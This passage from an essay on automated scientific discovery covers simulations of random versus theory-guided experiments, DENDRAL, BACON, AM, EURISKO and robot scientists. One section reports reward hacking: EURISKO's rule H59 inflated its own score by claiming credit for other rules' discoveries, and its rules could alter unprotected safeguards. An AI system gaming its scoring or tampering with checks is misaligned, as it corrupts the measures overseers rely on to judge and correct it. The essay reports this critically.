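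Dubova and colleagues ran further simulations in which data were scarce or the theory was already good, and in neither case did theory-motivated agents end up with better theories than random ones. In the first study, random choice was the best strategy, or tied for best, after only 50 observations. The Santa Fe Institute also describes the theories built on data from random experiments as the most predictive, so the advantage apparently does not depend on judging theories by compression alone. Dubova has said that all three researchers expected falsification and experiments that decide between rival theories to work best, and that they looked for a setting in which theory-guided agents did better but found none.

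Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, extended the model to allow for specialisation, because real scientists specialise and it could be unfair to test their theories outside their specialty. In 2,301 simulations, they scored each theory only on the region nearest to where its community had been working. Agents still overestimated how good their theories were, and more so when the world had more dimensions.

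Louis and Dubova mainly studied how scientists copy one another. Agents in their model could take over part of a colleague's network, and they varied how strongly agents preferred colleagues whose theories seemed successful. A strong preference eliminated poor theories but also narrowed the range that the community explored, so the community missed better theories and the overestimate grew. When agents adjusted whom they copied to maximise apparent success, their actual performance fell. Apparent success is a proxy, and selecting on it did the kind of damage that Goodhart's law predicts. The extension does not compare random and theory-motivated experiments again, so it supports the account of the illusion more than the ranking of strategies.

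### Four models of human cognition

The original model represented nature as clusters of normal distributions, which is an odd choice, and theories as autoencoders, which few scientists use for theirs. *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, 2023) changed both. Dubova was a coauthor, so the study is not an independent check, but it kept little of the original model.

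Four established models of how people think served as the truth. One describes how people sort objects into categories while ignoring a distractor, and another describes how they choose between gambles. The third covers the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "GREEN" printed in red, and the fourth covers switching between tasks. Each model takes three to six experimental variables and returns the probability of a response. The theory was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the variables and their interactions into a probability.

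Besides random and novelty sampling, Musslick and colleagues tested three strategies that relied on the current theory. "Least confident" sampling chose conditions where the theory's prediction was closest to 50%. "Model comparison" chose conditions where the theory disagreed most with a simpler version that left out interactions. Falsification used a separate network to predict where the theory's error would be largest, and chose those conditions. Each run began with ten evenly spaced conditions and added ten more in each of 50 rounds. Each pairing of strategy and model had 20 runs, for a total of 400 simulations. The table compares each strategy's final error, measured over all permitted conditions, with the error under random sampling. A tie means no statistically significant difference.

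| Truth | Novelty | Least confident | Model comparison | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting objects | Tie | Tie | 39% higher | 25% higher |
| Choosing between gambles | Tie | Tie | 1% higher | 2% lower |
| Stroop task | Tie | 3% higher | 4% higher | 4% higher |
| Switching tasks | Tie | Tie | 37% higher | 23% higher |

Random sampling won eight of the 16 comparisons, tied seven and lost one. On the task-switching model, falsification and model comparison both produced theories that got worse with each round of data.

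The exception was gambles, where falsification came out slightly ahead. This shows that a theory-driven strategy can win, but it is a weak example because gambles were the only case where no strategy produced a usable theory. The average squared error was about 0.39 under every strategy, whereas always predicting a probability of one half would give an error of at most 0.25.

Musslick and colleagues attribute the success of random sampling to the variety of the data it collects. Their maps of the chosen conditions support this, since falsification and model comparison kept to narrow regions while random and novelty sampling spread out. Their statistical evidence is less convincing, because the correlation they report between final error and the variance of the measured responses is positive (0.51), meaning that more variance went with more error. That figure pools all four models, and the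 gambles had both the most variable responses and the largest errors, which may be enough to explain the correlation. Least confident sampling also tied with random sampling on three models, although its responses had only about a tenth of the variance. Variety in the conditions tried probably matters more than variety in the responses.

### How far the result carries

In these simulations, an agent's theory is only what its network or regression has learned from the data so far. The main comparison is therefore between experiments guided mostly by that learning and experiments chosen at random. Only the runs in which agents began with good theories come close to testing a theoretical prior.

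The random agents also had some prior knowledge, because someone had decided which variables existed and what values they could take. Jessica Hullman raised this point about the preprint in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022). She found random sampling appealing as a remedy for fields that keep repeating one narrow kind of experiment, but wrote that a researcher needs at least an implicit theory of what a space contains to sample it at random. Dubova replied in the comments that perfectly theory-neutral experiments are probably unachievable, and asked whether perfect falsification is any more achievable. She also accepted that a theory may limit the dimensions a scientist considers, and said the simulations provided no evidence for or against doing so.

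The simulations give every agent the knowledge of what to consider, which is a large concession for a study of automated discovery. Much of Adam's prior knowledge went into deciding which genes and enzymes to consider at all.

Another limitation is that the theory-motivated agents in the first simulation use their theories only to rank observations they already have, and then look nearby. In practice, scientists can also use a theory to choose conditions that no earlier result had suggested. For example, astronomers photographed stars around the eclipsed Sun in 1919 because general relativity predicted how far the Sun would bend their light. Finn, a commenter on Hullman's post, made a similar complaint about falsification, arguing that a scientist who wants to refute a theory works out which result would refute its central claims and does not just collect more data near the worst-fitting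 point. Dubova answered that scientific theories are seldom logical statements that a single result can refute, and that a graded measure of misfit probably gives falsification a better chance than an all-or-nothing one would.

The study by Musslick and colleagues partly answers this objection. Their falsification and model-comparison strategies could choose any permitted condition, however far from earlier data, and still mostly did worse than random experiments. But the two theories in their model comparison were a regression and a simplified version of it. Physicists who design an experiment to decide between rival theories usually have two different accounts of the mechanism, while the simulated agents had none. Finn thought adding causes to the model would favour theory, because an agent would then have to work out which of many variables to include and what role each played.

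The measure of success matters most. In both studies, a theory scores well if its average error is low across the whole domain. Random sampling has an advantage on this test because its experiments are drawn in much the same way as the test cases. Finn considered the result unsurprising for this reason. Another commenter, Peter G., objected that scientists want accuracy where it is useful and will give up some accuracy elsewhere to get it.

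The answer can be very different when the goal is to find something rare, as in Adam's problem. If each of the 13 enzymes has one gene, only 13 of the 78,000 possible pairs are true. A theory that predicted "no" for every pair would be right 99.98% of the time and would never find a gene. Random experiments would do little to correct it, since 20 pairs chosen at random would include a true one about once in 300 attempts. To find rare truths with few experiments, a search has to be narrow, although a narrow sample would be a fault in a survey. King's first robot scientist identified what particular genes do more cheaply when it chose its experiments than when it picked them at random.

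The objection does not rule out the illusion of success, because when a theory covers only some of the rare truths, its successes provide no evidence of the ones it misses.

### Mapping the space before sampling it

Some social scientists want to put broad sampling into practice. Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, argue that experiments in their field seldom produce cumulative knowledge, because each one tests a single idea under conditions that can't be compared with those of other experiments. They propose integrative experiment design, in which researchers first list every variable that might matter, including features of the task, the setting and the participants. Each possible experiment is then a point in a "design space". Researchers sample points from across the space and build theories that must predict the results at points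 not yet tried.

A study of subliminal cues illustrates the benefit. An earlier experiment had found that a cue people didn't notice could lead them to favour speed over accuracy, or the reverse. Baribault and colleagues randomised 16 features of the experiment, such as the colour of the cue, and ran nearly 5,000 small variants. The cue had an effect only in the part of the space where people could consciously see it. Peterson and colleagues had a less drastic result when they collected decisions on more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. They found that people's aversion to losses varied with the kind of gamble, whereas the classic theory assumed it was uniform. In both cases the original theory had come from a small and unrepresentative part of the space, as the simulations would predict.

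Almaatouq and colleagues, citing the preprint by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, value random sampling because it does not favour regions suggested by current hypotheses. But they do not think it is enough for large spaces. With 20 yes-or-no variables there are over a million possible experiments, and with 30, over a billion. For these spaces they recommend active learning, in which a statistical model fitted to a few random experiments chooses the next ones. This is learned guidance again, and it carries some of the risk seen in the simulations.

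Whether random sampling fails in a large space depends on how many variables each effect involves. With 30 yes-or-no variables, 1,000 random experiments cover only a millionth of the space, yet they include every combination of settings for any three variables about 125 times. That is plenty if each effect depends on only a few variables. An effect that appears only when ten variables all have the right setting would turn up about once, and probably no one would recognise it.

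Gollwitzer and Prager, two psychologists who commented on the proposal, argued against random sampling and wanted researchers to prioritize experiments that matter more on logical or theoretical grounds. Almaatouq and colleagues replied that their approach can accommodate such knowledge, but cited both simulation studies as evidence that random sampling is very robust when the aim is to uncover the truth. The simulations support this only when someone has already specified the space of possible experiments. In another commentary, Tunç and Tunç deny that anyone can specify it properly, because the list of potentially relevant variables is endless and researchers will leave out whatever their current paradigm treats as unimportant. Almaatouq and colleagues answer that researchers can revise the space, adding a missing variable if identical experiments keep giving different results and removing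 some variables if very different experiments give the same result. They add that researchers who run conventional experiments don't know all the relevant variables either. The reply is reasonable, but someone still has to think of the missing variable, because sampling the existing ones more widely will not identify it.

Dubova, Sloman and colleagues (2024) warn that integrative design could commit a field too early to the experiments and theories it already has. Their commentary, *Explore your experimental designs and theories before you exploit them!*, was printed with Almaatouq and colleagues' article. They give the example of vision researchers, who once worked mostly with artificial images. Sampling that space thoroughly would have produced comparable results, but only about artificial images. Researchers who tried natural scenes soon had to revise the leading theories of vision.

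Neither simulation includes such a step. The agents never propose a new variable or mechanism, and the same fitting procedure turns data into theories whichever strategy they follow. The results therefore bear on how to choose experiments once the variables are settled, and much less on whether a program should use theory to generate its hypotheses.

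## Early discovery programs: what their knowledge contributed

The simulated scientists in those studies started with a list of variables that someone else had drawn up. Programs that worked on real subjects needed such a list too, and it can be hard to tell who or what supplied it to the earliest ones. Between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s, researchers in the United States built programs that found chemical structures, laws of physics and mathematical concepts. They wrote most of the knowledge in by hand. DENDRAL's knowledge of chemistry is easy to locate because it is in explicit rules, but much of BACON's knowledge was in the table of data that people gave it, and much of AM's was in the programming language that its author used.

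### DENDRAL: ruling out molecules

A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and records the fragments' masses. A chemist who knows a compound's formula can use this record, the mass spectrum, to work out the compound's structure, meaning which atoms are bonded to which. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, the chemist Carl Djerassi and the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Bruce Buchanan built the program DENDRAL to do the same.

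DENDRAL had a planner, a generator and a tester. The planner used rules about how molecules break to infer constraints from the spectrum, such as a group of atoms that the molecule must contain. The generator then listed every structure that fitted the formula, the constraints and the rules of valence, which fix how many bonds each kind of atom forms. The tester predicted a spectrum for each structure and compared it with the real one.

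In 1970 the team published counts for a series of amines, compounds in which nitrogen is bonded to carbon. One of them, N,N-dimethyl-1-octadecylamine, has 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom.

| Information used | Structures remaining |
|---|---|
| Formula and valence rules | 14,715,813 |
| The same, plus the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| The same, plus nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

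An amine tends to break just beyond the carbon atom next to the nitrogen. Here the fragment has a mass of 58, so it contains the nitrogen and three carbons. The other 17 carbons can form 321,198 groups, and the count in the second row is exactly four times that number. The mass spectrum therefore seems to have narrowed the arrangement around the nitrogen to four possibilities and left the rest of the molecule undetermined. Nuclear magnetic resonance, a second kind of measurement, determined the rest by showing how many methyl groups the molecule had. A methyl group sits at the end of every branch, so a molecule with few of them must be a nearly straight chain.

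Counts like these measure the combined effect of knowledge and data. DENDRAL's rules were useless without a spectrum to apply them to, and with the mass spectrum alone they left more than a million candidates. The counts also don't show any saving in experiments, because the chemist had already made the measurements. DENDRAL saved computing time, since the same tester would have reached the same answer by checking all 14.7 million structures. If predicting each spectrum took one second, that would have taken 170 days.

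DENDRAL's performance depended on the quality of its rules. Early versions did badly on ketones and alcohols until Djerassi supplied more rules for eliminating implausible structures. An incorrect rule could also eliminate the true structure before it reached the tester.

The DENDRAL team proved mathematically that the program's generator listed every possible structure exactly once. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that DENDRAL often found structures that chemists had missed in their published lists of all the structures with a given formula. It found them by brute-force generation in a space defined by the rules of valence, without any help from Djerassi's rules.

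### Meta-DENDRAL: learning the rules

Writing the rules took a lot of expert time, so the team built a second program to learn them. Meta-DENDRAL took compounds with known structures and spectra and searched for rules about which bonds break. It first identified the breaks that could explain each peak. It then started from a general rule, that any bond may break, and made it more specific by adding features of the neighbouring atoms as long as the fit improved.

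In 1976 the team published rules that Meta-DENDRAL had found for three families of steroids called ketoandrostanes, for which chemists had published no rules. This is a stronger result than rediscovering a known law, because nobody could have written the answer into the program.

Meta-DENDRAL also started with some theory. The team told it, for example, that double bonds do not break, which ruled out many possible explanations of each peak. But it started with much less theory than Djerassi had supplied to DENDRAL, and it learned the rest from data. The learned rules then went into DENDRAL, where they served as a theoretical prior for the next unknown compound. Such a prior can take little work per compound, because the work of learning a rule is spread over every later compound it helps to identify.

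### BACON and Kepler's third law

Pat Langley wrote the first version of BACON in the late 1970s and developed later versions with Herbert Simon and others. It looked for laws in tables of numbers and knew nothing about the subject the numbers came from. Its main rules were:

- If two quantities rise together, consider their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, consider their product.
- If a quantity stays the same in every row, report it as a law.

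Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to its orbital period, P. For example, three imaginary planets at distances of 1, 4 and 9 could have periods of 1, 8 and 27.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

The planets' distances (D) and periods (P) rise together, so BACON forms the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two as well. The result, D³/P², equals 1 for every planet, and BACON reports that the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period.

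The rules reach the law in three steps, but they save little search. Two quantities can combine in only 14 essentially different ways if each appears with a whole-number power from one to three, so a program that tried all 14 would also find the law almost at once.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that BACON had received exactly the data it needed. People had chosen the two relevant variables and left out everything else that Kepler knew or believed about the planets. In their view, the hard part of Kepler's work was arriving at those two variables. Even choosing the first, a planet's distance from the Sun, depends on theory, since it is an odd thing to tabulate for anyone who thinks the planets circle the Earth.

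In a laboratory session, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what the numbers meant, and four of them found Kepler's law. These four had no astronomy to guide them, so the result lends some support to the view that the figures contain most of what is needed to find the law.

The objection undermines the idea that BACON succeeded without a theory of its domain, though not the use of its rules for the last step. The people who prepared the data knew plenty of astronomy, even though the program's rules contained none. Modern equation finders may also depend on knowledge supplied in this way.

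If the table had contained 20 quantities instead of two, BACON would have had 190 pairs and 2,660 possible combinations to test. A computer can do that easily, but Kepler knew of only six planets, and with so few rows some combinations could look roughly constant by chance. Choosing the variables beforehand therefore protects against false positives as well as saving time.

### AM: concepts, rules and an agenda

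Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM for his doctorate at Stanford in 1976. Its task was to find interesting mathematics, with no table of data and no particular problem to solve. It started with about 100 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union. Each concept was a record with spaces for a definition, examples, more general and more specific concepts, and a number rating its worth.

Lenat listed 243 rules for extending these records. Some were for proposing tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising its definition. Others were for carrying out the tasks or judging whether the results were interesting. AM kept its tasks on an agenda, each with a rating and the reasons for doing it, and repeatedly worked on the highest-rated task. The results led to further tasks.

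AM usually created a new concept by editing an old one. Each concept's definition included a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checked that an object was a set and that all its members were sets. AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places to get a test for lists of lists. It then created a record for the new concept, and might later look for examples and patterns.

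AM developed the concept of number in this way from a test of whether two lists were equally long. It went on to addition and multiplication, and then divisors. One of its rules was to look at extreme cases, which led it to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes. Lenat (1977) reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour, including that every whole number above 1 factorises uniquely into primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

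AM did not keep this up. As it built new concepts from old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and editing long definitions seldom produced anything useful. It also had no rules suited to the number theory it had reached, and could not invent any. Haase (1987) noted in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines close, but that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

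### What Ritchie and Hanna could not find

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984) tried to work out from Lenat's thesis how AM worked. They concluded that its techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, and used it to illustrate a wider problem with AI research built around large programs.

Lenat had described the control structure as simply taking the top task from the agenda. Ritchie and Hanna found that some rules could not work that way, because they depended on what other rules had already tried. Other rules relied on terms that Lenat never defined, such as "structurally similar" expressions. AM also had a rule that raised the priority of any task involving something the user had recently mentioned, so a mathematician using the program could steer it toward promising areas without writing any mathematics into it.

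Lenat accepted much of this. He said he had coded some groups of rules as single large pieces, so that by one count AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big. He maintained that the control structure was as simple as he had reported and that the complications lay in the rules. His reply does little to show what AM's knowledge contributed, because it means that the published rules were only summaries of the working ones.

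### Knowledge hidden in the language

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a reply by Lenat and Brown in the same journal issue, shifted much of the credit for AM's success from its rules to Lisp. Lisp grew out of mathematical work on functions, and many elementary mathematical concepts have very short definitions in it. AM edited short Lisp programs, and a small edit often gives another short program that a mathematician can recognise as a concept. Lenat and Brown conceded that any system that generated enough short Lisp programs would produce some recognisable concepts.

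The language a program uses to express concepts can greatly affect its chance of discovering one. Suppose a program strings together random symbols from a vocabulary of ten. If its language expresses a concept in three symbols, the program has a one in 1,000 chance of writing it on each attempt. If another language needs ten symbols, the chance is one in 10 billion. The first language makes the discovery ten million times as likely, although neither program contains a rule about the concept. Someone who inspected only the rules would conclude that both programs lacked a theoretical prior.

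Lenat's second example from AM was the bag, a collection that can contain the same thing more than once. Bags are a natural way to represent the numbers that go into a sum, and Lenat wrote that because AM started with them, its discovery of arithmetic meant little. He advised researchers who study discovery to avoid well-developed fields, because a good representation already exists in them and the program's author is likely to build it in without noticing.

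The best evidence for the diagnosis is what happened when Lenat applied the same methods to a different subject. Starting in 1976, he tried to get a program to invent new rules by editing its existing ones, as AM had edited concepts. The results were repeatedly terrible. Each rule consisted of two large blocks of Lisp, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and a random edit to a large block of code usually breaks it.

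Over the next six years Lenat divided the blocks into many small parts, each with its own purpose, reducing their average length from 60 lines to three. The same editing operations then began to produce a high proportion of useful rules. This comes close to an ablation, since the representation changed while the operations did not. But other parts of the program also changed during those years, and Lenat gave no before-and-after hit rates.

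If Lenat and Brown are right, AM is weak evidence either way on whether theory helps. Its rules may have contributed less than they seemed to, but even unguided editing of Lisp programs would rely on prior knowledge, because Lisp was already biased towards mathematics.

### EURISKO: rules that edit rules

This work led to EURISKO, in which Lenat gave each rule the same kind of record as any other concept so that rules could examine and change other rules. He condensed most of AM's 243 rules into 50 for mathematics and later applied EURISKO to seven other areas, including circuit design, games and its own Lisp code.

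EURISKO had a rule called H12 that had succeeded many times, and another rule that recommended generalising anything with such a record. It therefore copied H12 and replaced an "and" in the copy's conditions with an "or". The copy's conditions were met much more often, but it was useful no more often than H12, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions. It gave each new rule only some chance of being followed, tracked how they performed, and eventually kept the one about "and" and "or" and a variant of another.

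In 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO considered about 1,000 new concepts and judged 200 of them interesting. This is a hit rate of 20%, but it is based on EURISKO's own judgement, which a person later confirmed. Of the 200, eleven were valuable new rules and seven were useful new kinds of part for its records. Lenat added that EURISKO had found no powerful new rules specific to set theory or number theory.

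Lenat directly compared guided and random search once, in a simulation of evolving animals. EURISKO formed rules about which changes tended to occur together in successful offspring and used them to guide later mutations. A single mutation could then produce thicker fur, whiter fur and smaller ears. Lenat wrote that evolution "progressed almost not at all" under random mutation and quickly under the rules, but he gave no numbers. The rules came from earlier generations of the simulation, so the comparison supports learned guidance more than theoretical prior knowledge.

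### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO became famous for designing a fleet of spaceships for a tournament of the war game Traveller. Each player had a budget of a trillion credits and had to follow more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat entered these rules as 146 concepts and gave EURISKO a sensible starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for general lessons in the result. It made changes at random at first, but soon began using these lessons to guide them.

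The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the oddities that EURISKO had exploited, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour. Some of what it had learned still applied, including that the best choice was usually close to an extreme but not at it.

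A journalist's account of the first win, the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, explains that testing every possible fleet would have wasted most of the computer's time on nonsense. This is true, because a single ship had about 50 features with about ten settings each, which allows about 10⁵⁰ designs. EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours, and a battle took between two and 30 minutes, so it could have simulated at most 39,000 battles.

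But exhaustive search is a weak baseline. A much stronger one would be a program that made random changes to the same starting fleet and kept whichever versions won. Even without any lessons, the simulator's results would guide it toward better fleets. Lenat reported no such run for Traveller.

Lenat also took part in the search. Each morning he went through the night's results, deleting rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He estimated that about 60% of the credit for the win was his and 40% EURISKO's, and said that neither could have won alone. His edits added expert judgement during the search, so a list of what EURISKO knew at the start would leave it out.

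The second-place fleet in the 1981 tournament was similar to the winning one but less extreme. Unless that player also had a program like EURISKO, a person had found much the same kind of design without one, which counts against the claim that neither Lenat nor EURISKO could have won alone.

Most of the other players brought about 20 large ships with big guns, the kind of fleet that the game's designers had also found best in their own computer analysis. Lenat thought EURISKO did well partly because it lacked common sense and had few preconceptions about good fleets. If so, the human players had a theoretical prior that suited real warfare but misled them in Traveller. The game's rules contained quirks that no theory of naval combat would predict. For example, a hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first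 hit left 100, which was still enough.

Whether such a design is a discovery depends on the goal. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and the simulator applied the tournament's rules, so the crew trick was a legitimate discovery. For someone who wanted to improve real ships, it would be a degenerate hypothesis.

### A rule that took credit for others' work

EURISKO also exploited a flaw in its own scoring. It gave each rule a worth, up to about 1,000, that depended partly on the discoveries the rule had helped make. H59, one of the first rules it wrote, quickly reached 999. Lenat could not see why until he monitored it closely and found that whenever any rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

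The formal arguments predict this drift toward exploits, and it happened in a small program whose author checked it daily. Lenat looked into the rule because its score was high, so a rule that inflated its score less might have lasted longer.

H59 was hard to stop because EURISKO's rules had full access to the program's code and could have altered any safeguard written there. Lenat therefore added a small layer of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. This prevents a rule from tampering with the scoring, but not from exploiting a flaw in what the scoring measures, as with the oversized crews in Traveller, which required no access to protected code.

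EURISKO wrote another rule to delete all machine-written rules because they were terrible. That rule applied to itself and was among the first EURISKO deleted, which Lenat called lucky.

### What the recovered code can settle

For 40 years almost nobody could check these accounts. Lenat guarded EURISKO's source code and later said he had kept no copy. After his death in 2023, a programmer who writes as White_Flame found the code for both AM and EURISKO in an archive of old Stanford files. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another programmer, seveno4, has since run EURISKO "with almost no changes". The version that seveno4 published as *EURISKO* includes instructions for running it but no results.

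The recovery shows that EURISKO existed and that its code works. No published study appears to have used the code to test Lenat's claims. Repeating the Traveller runs would be difficult anyway, because the program does not include the judgements Lenat made each morning.

The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw developed in 1955 and 1956, searched for proofs in logic and eventually proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) reports running a 1963 version of its code on a modern computer, where it proved 16 of the 23 theorems attempted. A rerun like this can confirm that a program did roughly what its developers reported, but learning what its rules contributed would require running it again without them.

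Haase wrote a new version of EURISKO called Cyrano, which, like AM, arrived at numbers after starting from operations on sets. AM's best-known result therefore did not depend on Lenat's particular code or on his presence. But Cyrano builds on the same ideas and may share the same helpful representation, so its success does not show whether the rules or the language produced the result.

### What a success without a control run can establish

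Luck is an unlikely explanation for EURISKO's two Traveller tournament wins. Each tournament had six rounds, and one loss eliminated a player. If every match had been an even contest, a given player would have had a 1 in 64 chance of winning one tournament and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of winning both. EURISKO's fleets were therefore almost certainly better than most of their rivals. The tournaments were also an independent test, because Lenat controlled neither the opponents nor the rules.

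Such a win shows what the program, its starting knowledge, its representation and the person supervising it could do together, but not how much each contributed. Lenat's 60/40 split of the credit and the value attributed to AM's and BACON's rules are claims about what would have happened if one part had been missing, and only a run without that part can test them.

Readers also can't work out a program's hit rate unless the author reports its failures along with its successes. Lenat did this better than most. He wrote that EURISKO had produced both valuable concepts and useful new rules in only two of the eight areas where he had tried it, Traveller and circuit design. In circuit design, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. He then listed conditions under which automated discovery works, such as a large and little-explored space, and found that those two areas met them best.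 He admitted that this was circular, since he had derived the conditions from the same cases.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but "a methodological failure of AI", because nobody had then studied why it succeeded and failed. For EURISKO, at least, such a study is now possible. An experimenter could give the recovered program and a random mutator the same starting fleet, simulator and number of battles, then play the resulting fleets against each other. Repeating this with and without a person to delete bad rules would also measure Lenat's contribution.

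## Robot laboratories: measured gains from guided experiments

EURISKO never had a control run, but a robot laboratory makes one easy because the robot can repeat the same search under different rules for choosing experiments. King, Whelan and colleagues ran such a comparison with a forerunner of Adam in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004).

The robot had to rediscover the functions of eight genes that help yeast make the amino acids tryptophan, tyrosine and phenylalanine. Biochemists already knew the chain of reactions and most of the genes involved, so the team could check the robot's answers. For each gene, the team had a yeast strain that lacked it and could grow only if the medium supplied something the strain could no longer make.

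*Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) illustrates the reasoning with another gene from the same pathway, YPR060C. Yeast without this gene does not grow on the basic medium. Adding chorismate, a compound from the middle of the pathway, makes no difference, but adding prephenate, the next compound, restores growth. The missing enzyme is therefore probably the one that turns chorismate into prephenate.

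### Choosing among 360 experiments

Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes a laboratory with nine compounds to add, singly or in pairs, which makes 45 media for each strain and 360 possible experiments. The robot could test four strains every 48 hours, so running all of them would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations suggested that five rounds, or ten days, would settle most of the genes, so the team made that the limit.

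The program represented the pathway as a network of reactions. It predicted that a strain would grow only if the network contained a route from the compounds in the medium to all three amino acids. Each hypothesis assigned the missing gene to one enzyme, and each result eliminated the hypotheses it contradicted.

The team compared three ways of choosing the next test. One picked at random and another always took the cheapest test left. The third estimated, for every available test, the total cost of reaching an answer if the robot ran that test next, and chose the lowest. An exact calculation would have to compare every possible sequence of tests, which quickly becomes infeasible. Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, in *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics*, describe the approximation that the program used:

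expected cost ≈ C + p × m × J(growth) + (1 − p) × m × J(no growth)

Here C is the price of the test, p is the probability that the yeast will grow, and m is the average price of the other tests. The program gets p by adding up the probabilities of the hypotheses that predict growth. J is the estimated number of further tests needed to single out one hypothesis after each result.

Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely and the other tests cost $100 on average. Test A costs $10 and separates one hypothesis from the other three. It has a one in four chance of ending the search. Otherwise three hypotheses remain, and the formula allows for two more tests, so the expected cost is 10 + ¾ × 100 × 2 = $160. Test B costs $50 and splits the hypotheses two and two, which leaves one more test whatever the result, so its expected cost is $150. The program would choose B, although it costs five times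 as much as A.

In the laboratory, reaching a given accuracy with this rule took a third of the chemical costs of always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth of the costs of choosing at random. King and colleagues also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. The best of them needed about as many rounds as the robot.

### Where the hundredfold saving came from

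Much of the saving over random choice came from avoiding one expensive chemical. On Aberystwyth's price list, phosphoenolpyruvate costs over 900 times as much as the cheapest compound, and it appears in nine of the 45 media. If a pair of compounds costs the sum of their prices, a random test costs about 2,100 units on average, but only about 270 if the robot never uses phosphoenolpyruvate. Random choice among the remaining media would therefore have cut costs almost eightfold without any knowledge of biochemistry.

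The threefold saving over the always-cheapest rule better shows what the model's predictions added, because both rules took prices into account. The cheapest tests often cannot distinguish between the remaining hypotheses.

Bryant and colleagues had found a much larger advantage in simulation, where reaching some levels of accuracy cost five orders of magnitude less with the rule than with random choice. Noise may explain part of the difference. In *The Robot Scientist Project*, King, Young and colleagues (2005) estimated the noise in the robot's growth judgments at about 25%, mostly because the equipment was not sterile and samples contaminated one another.

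All three rules for choosing tests worked with the same model of metabolism. The random arm ignored the model only when choosing tests, and still used it to form and eliminate hypotheses. The study therefore measures the value of choosing tests well, but cannot show the value of the model itself because every arm used it.

The model was also unusually reliable, since the team had built it to fit both the textbooks and their own growth experiments. The right answer was always among the hypotheses, so the robot only had to find it. This probably explains why guided choice did better than random choice here but worse in most of the simulated communities, whose agents had to build a theory of an entire domain from scratch.

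For five of the eight genes, even the best choice of tests could not identify a single enzyme, because the laboratory lacked the compounds needed to distinguish the last two to four candidates. In those cases, the set of remaining candidates counted as the correct solution.

### Adam's results, recounted

Adam repeated the 2004 experiments with full automation and did slightly better. Its main task was harder, because nobody knew which genes encoded its 13 "orphan" enzymes. The earlier program had derived its hypotheses by logic from a model of about ten reactions. King and colleagues expected this to fail for a model of more than 1,000 reactions, so Adam relied on sequence similarity instead. Testing 6,000 genes with every pairing of 500 compounds would have taken about 1.5 billion experiments, so exhaustive testing was not feasible.

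In the published results, 18 of Adam's 20 hypotheses passed the test with a p-value below 0.05, a hit rate of 90%. The usual count of 12 is lower, apparently because it leaves out the mistake about YIL033C and five hypotheses for which biologists already had good evidence.

The study's *Supporting Online Material* explains that Adam classed some enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. The literature supported six of Adam's hypotheses, and five of these passed the growth test. The sixth, about the gene YLR017W, was correct but had a p-value of 0.14. These results suggest that the test has reasonable power to detect true hypotheses, although six cases are very few.

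The team manually checked three conclusions by purifying the proteins and measuring their activity. One of the three, about YGL202W, was also among the six in the literature. Independent evidence therefore supports eight of the 20 hypotheses but only two of the 12 new ones, and for one of those two the team wrote only that the gene "probably" encodes the enzyme. The other ten new hypotheses rest on Adam's growth tests. Running the same tests on unrelated genes would have shown how often a false hypothesis passes.

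King's group has since built a system that includes a language model, described in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026). The system learned logical rules from about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. It then combined these rules with measurements of amino acids inside yeast cells to produce 1,933 hypotheses, most of them about how an amino acid affects the yeast's resistance to some stress. The language model designed the experiments.

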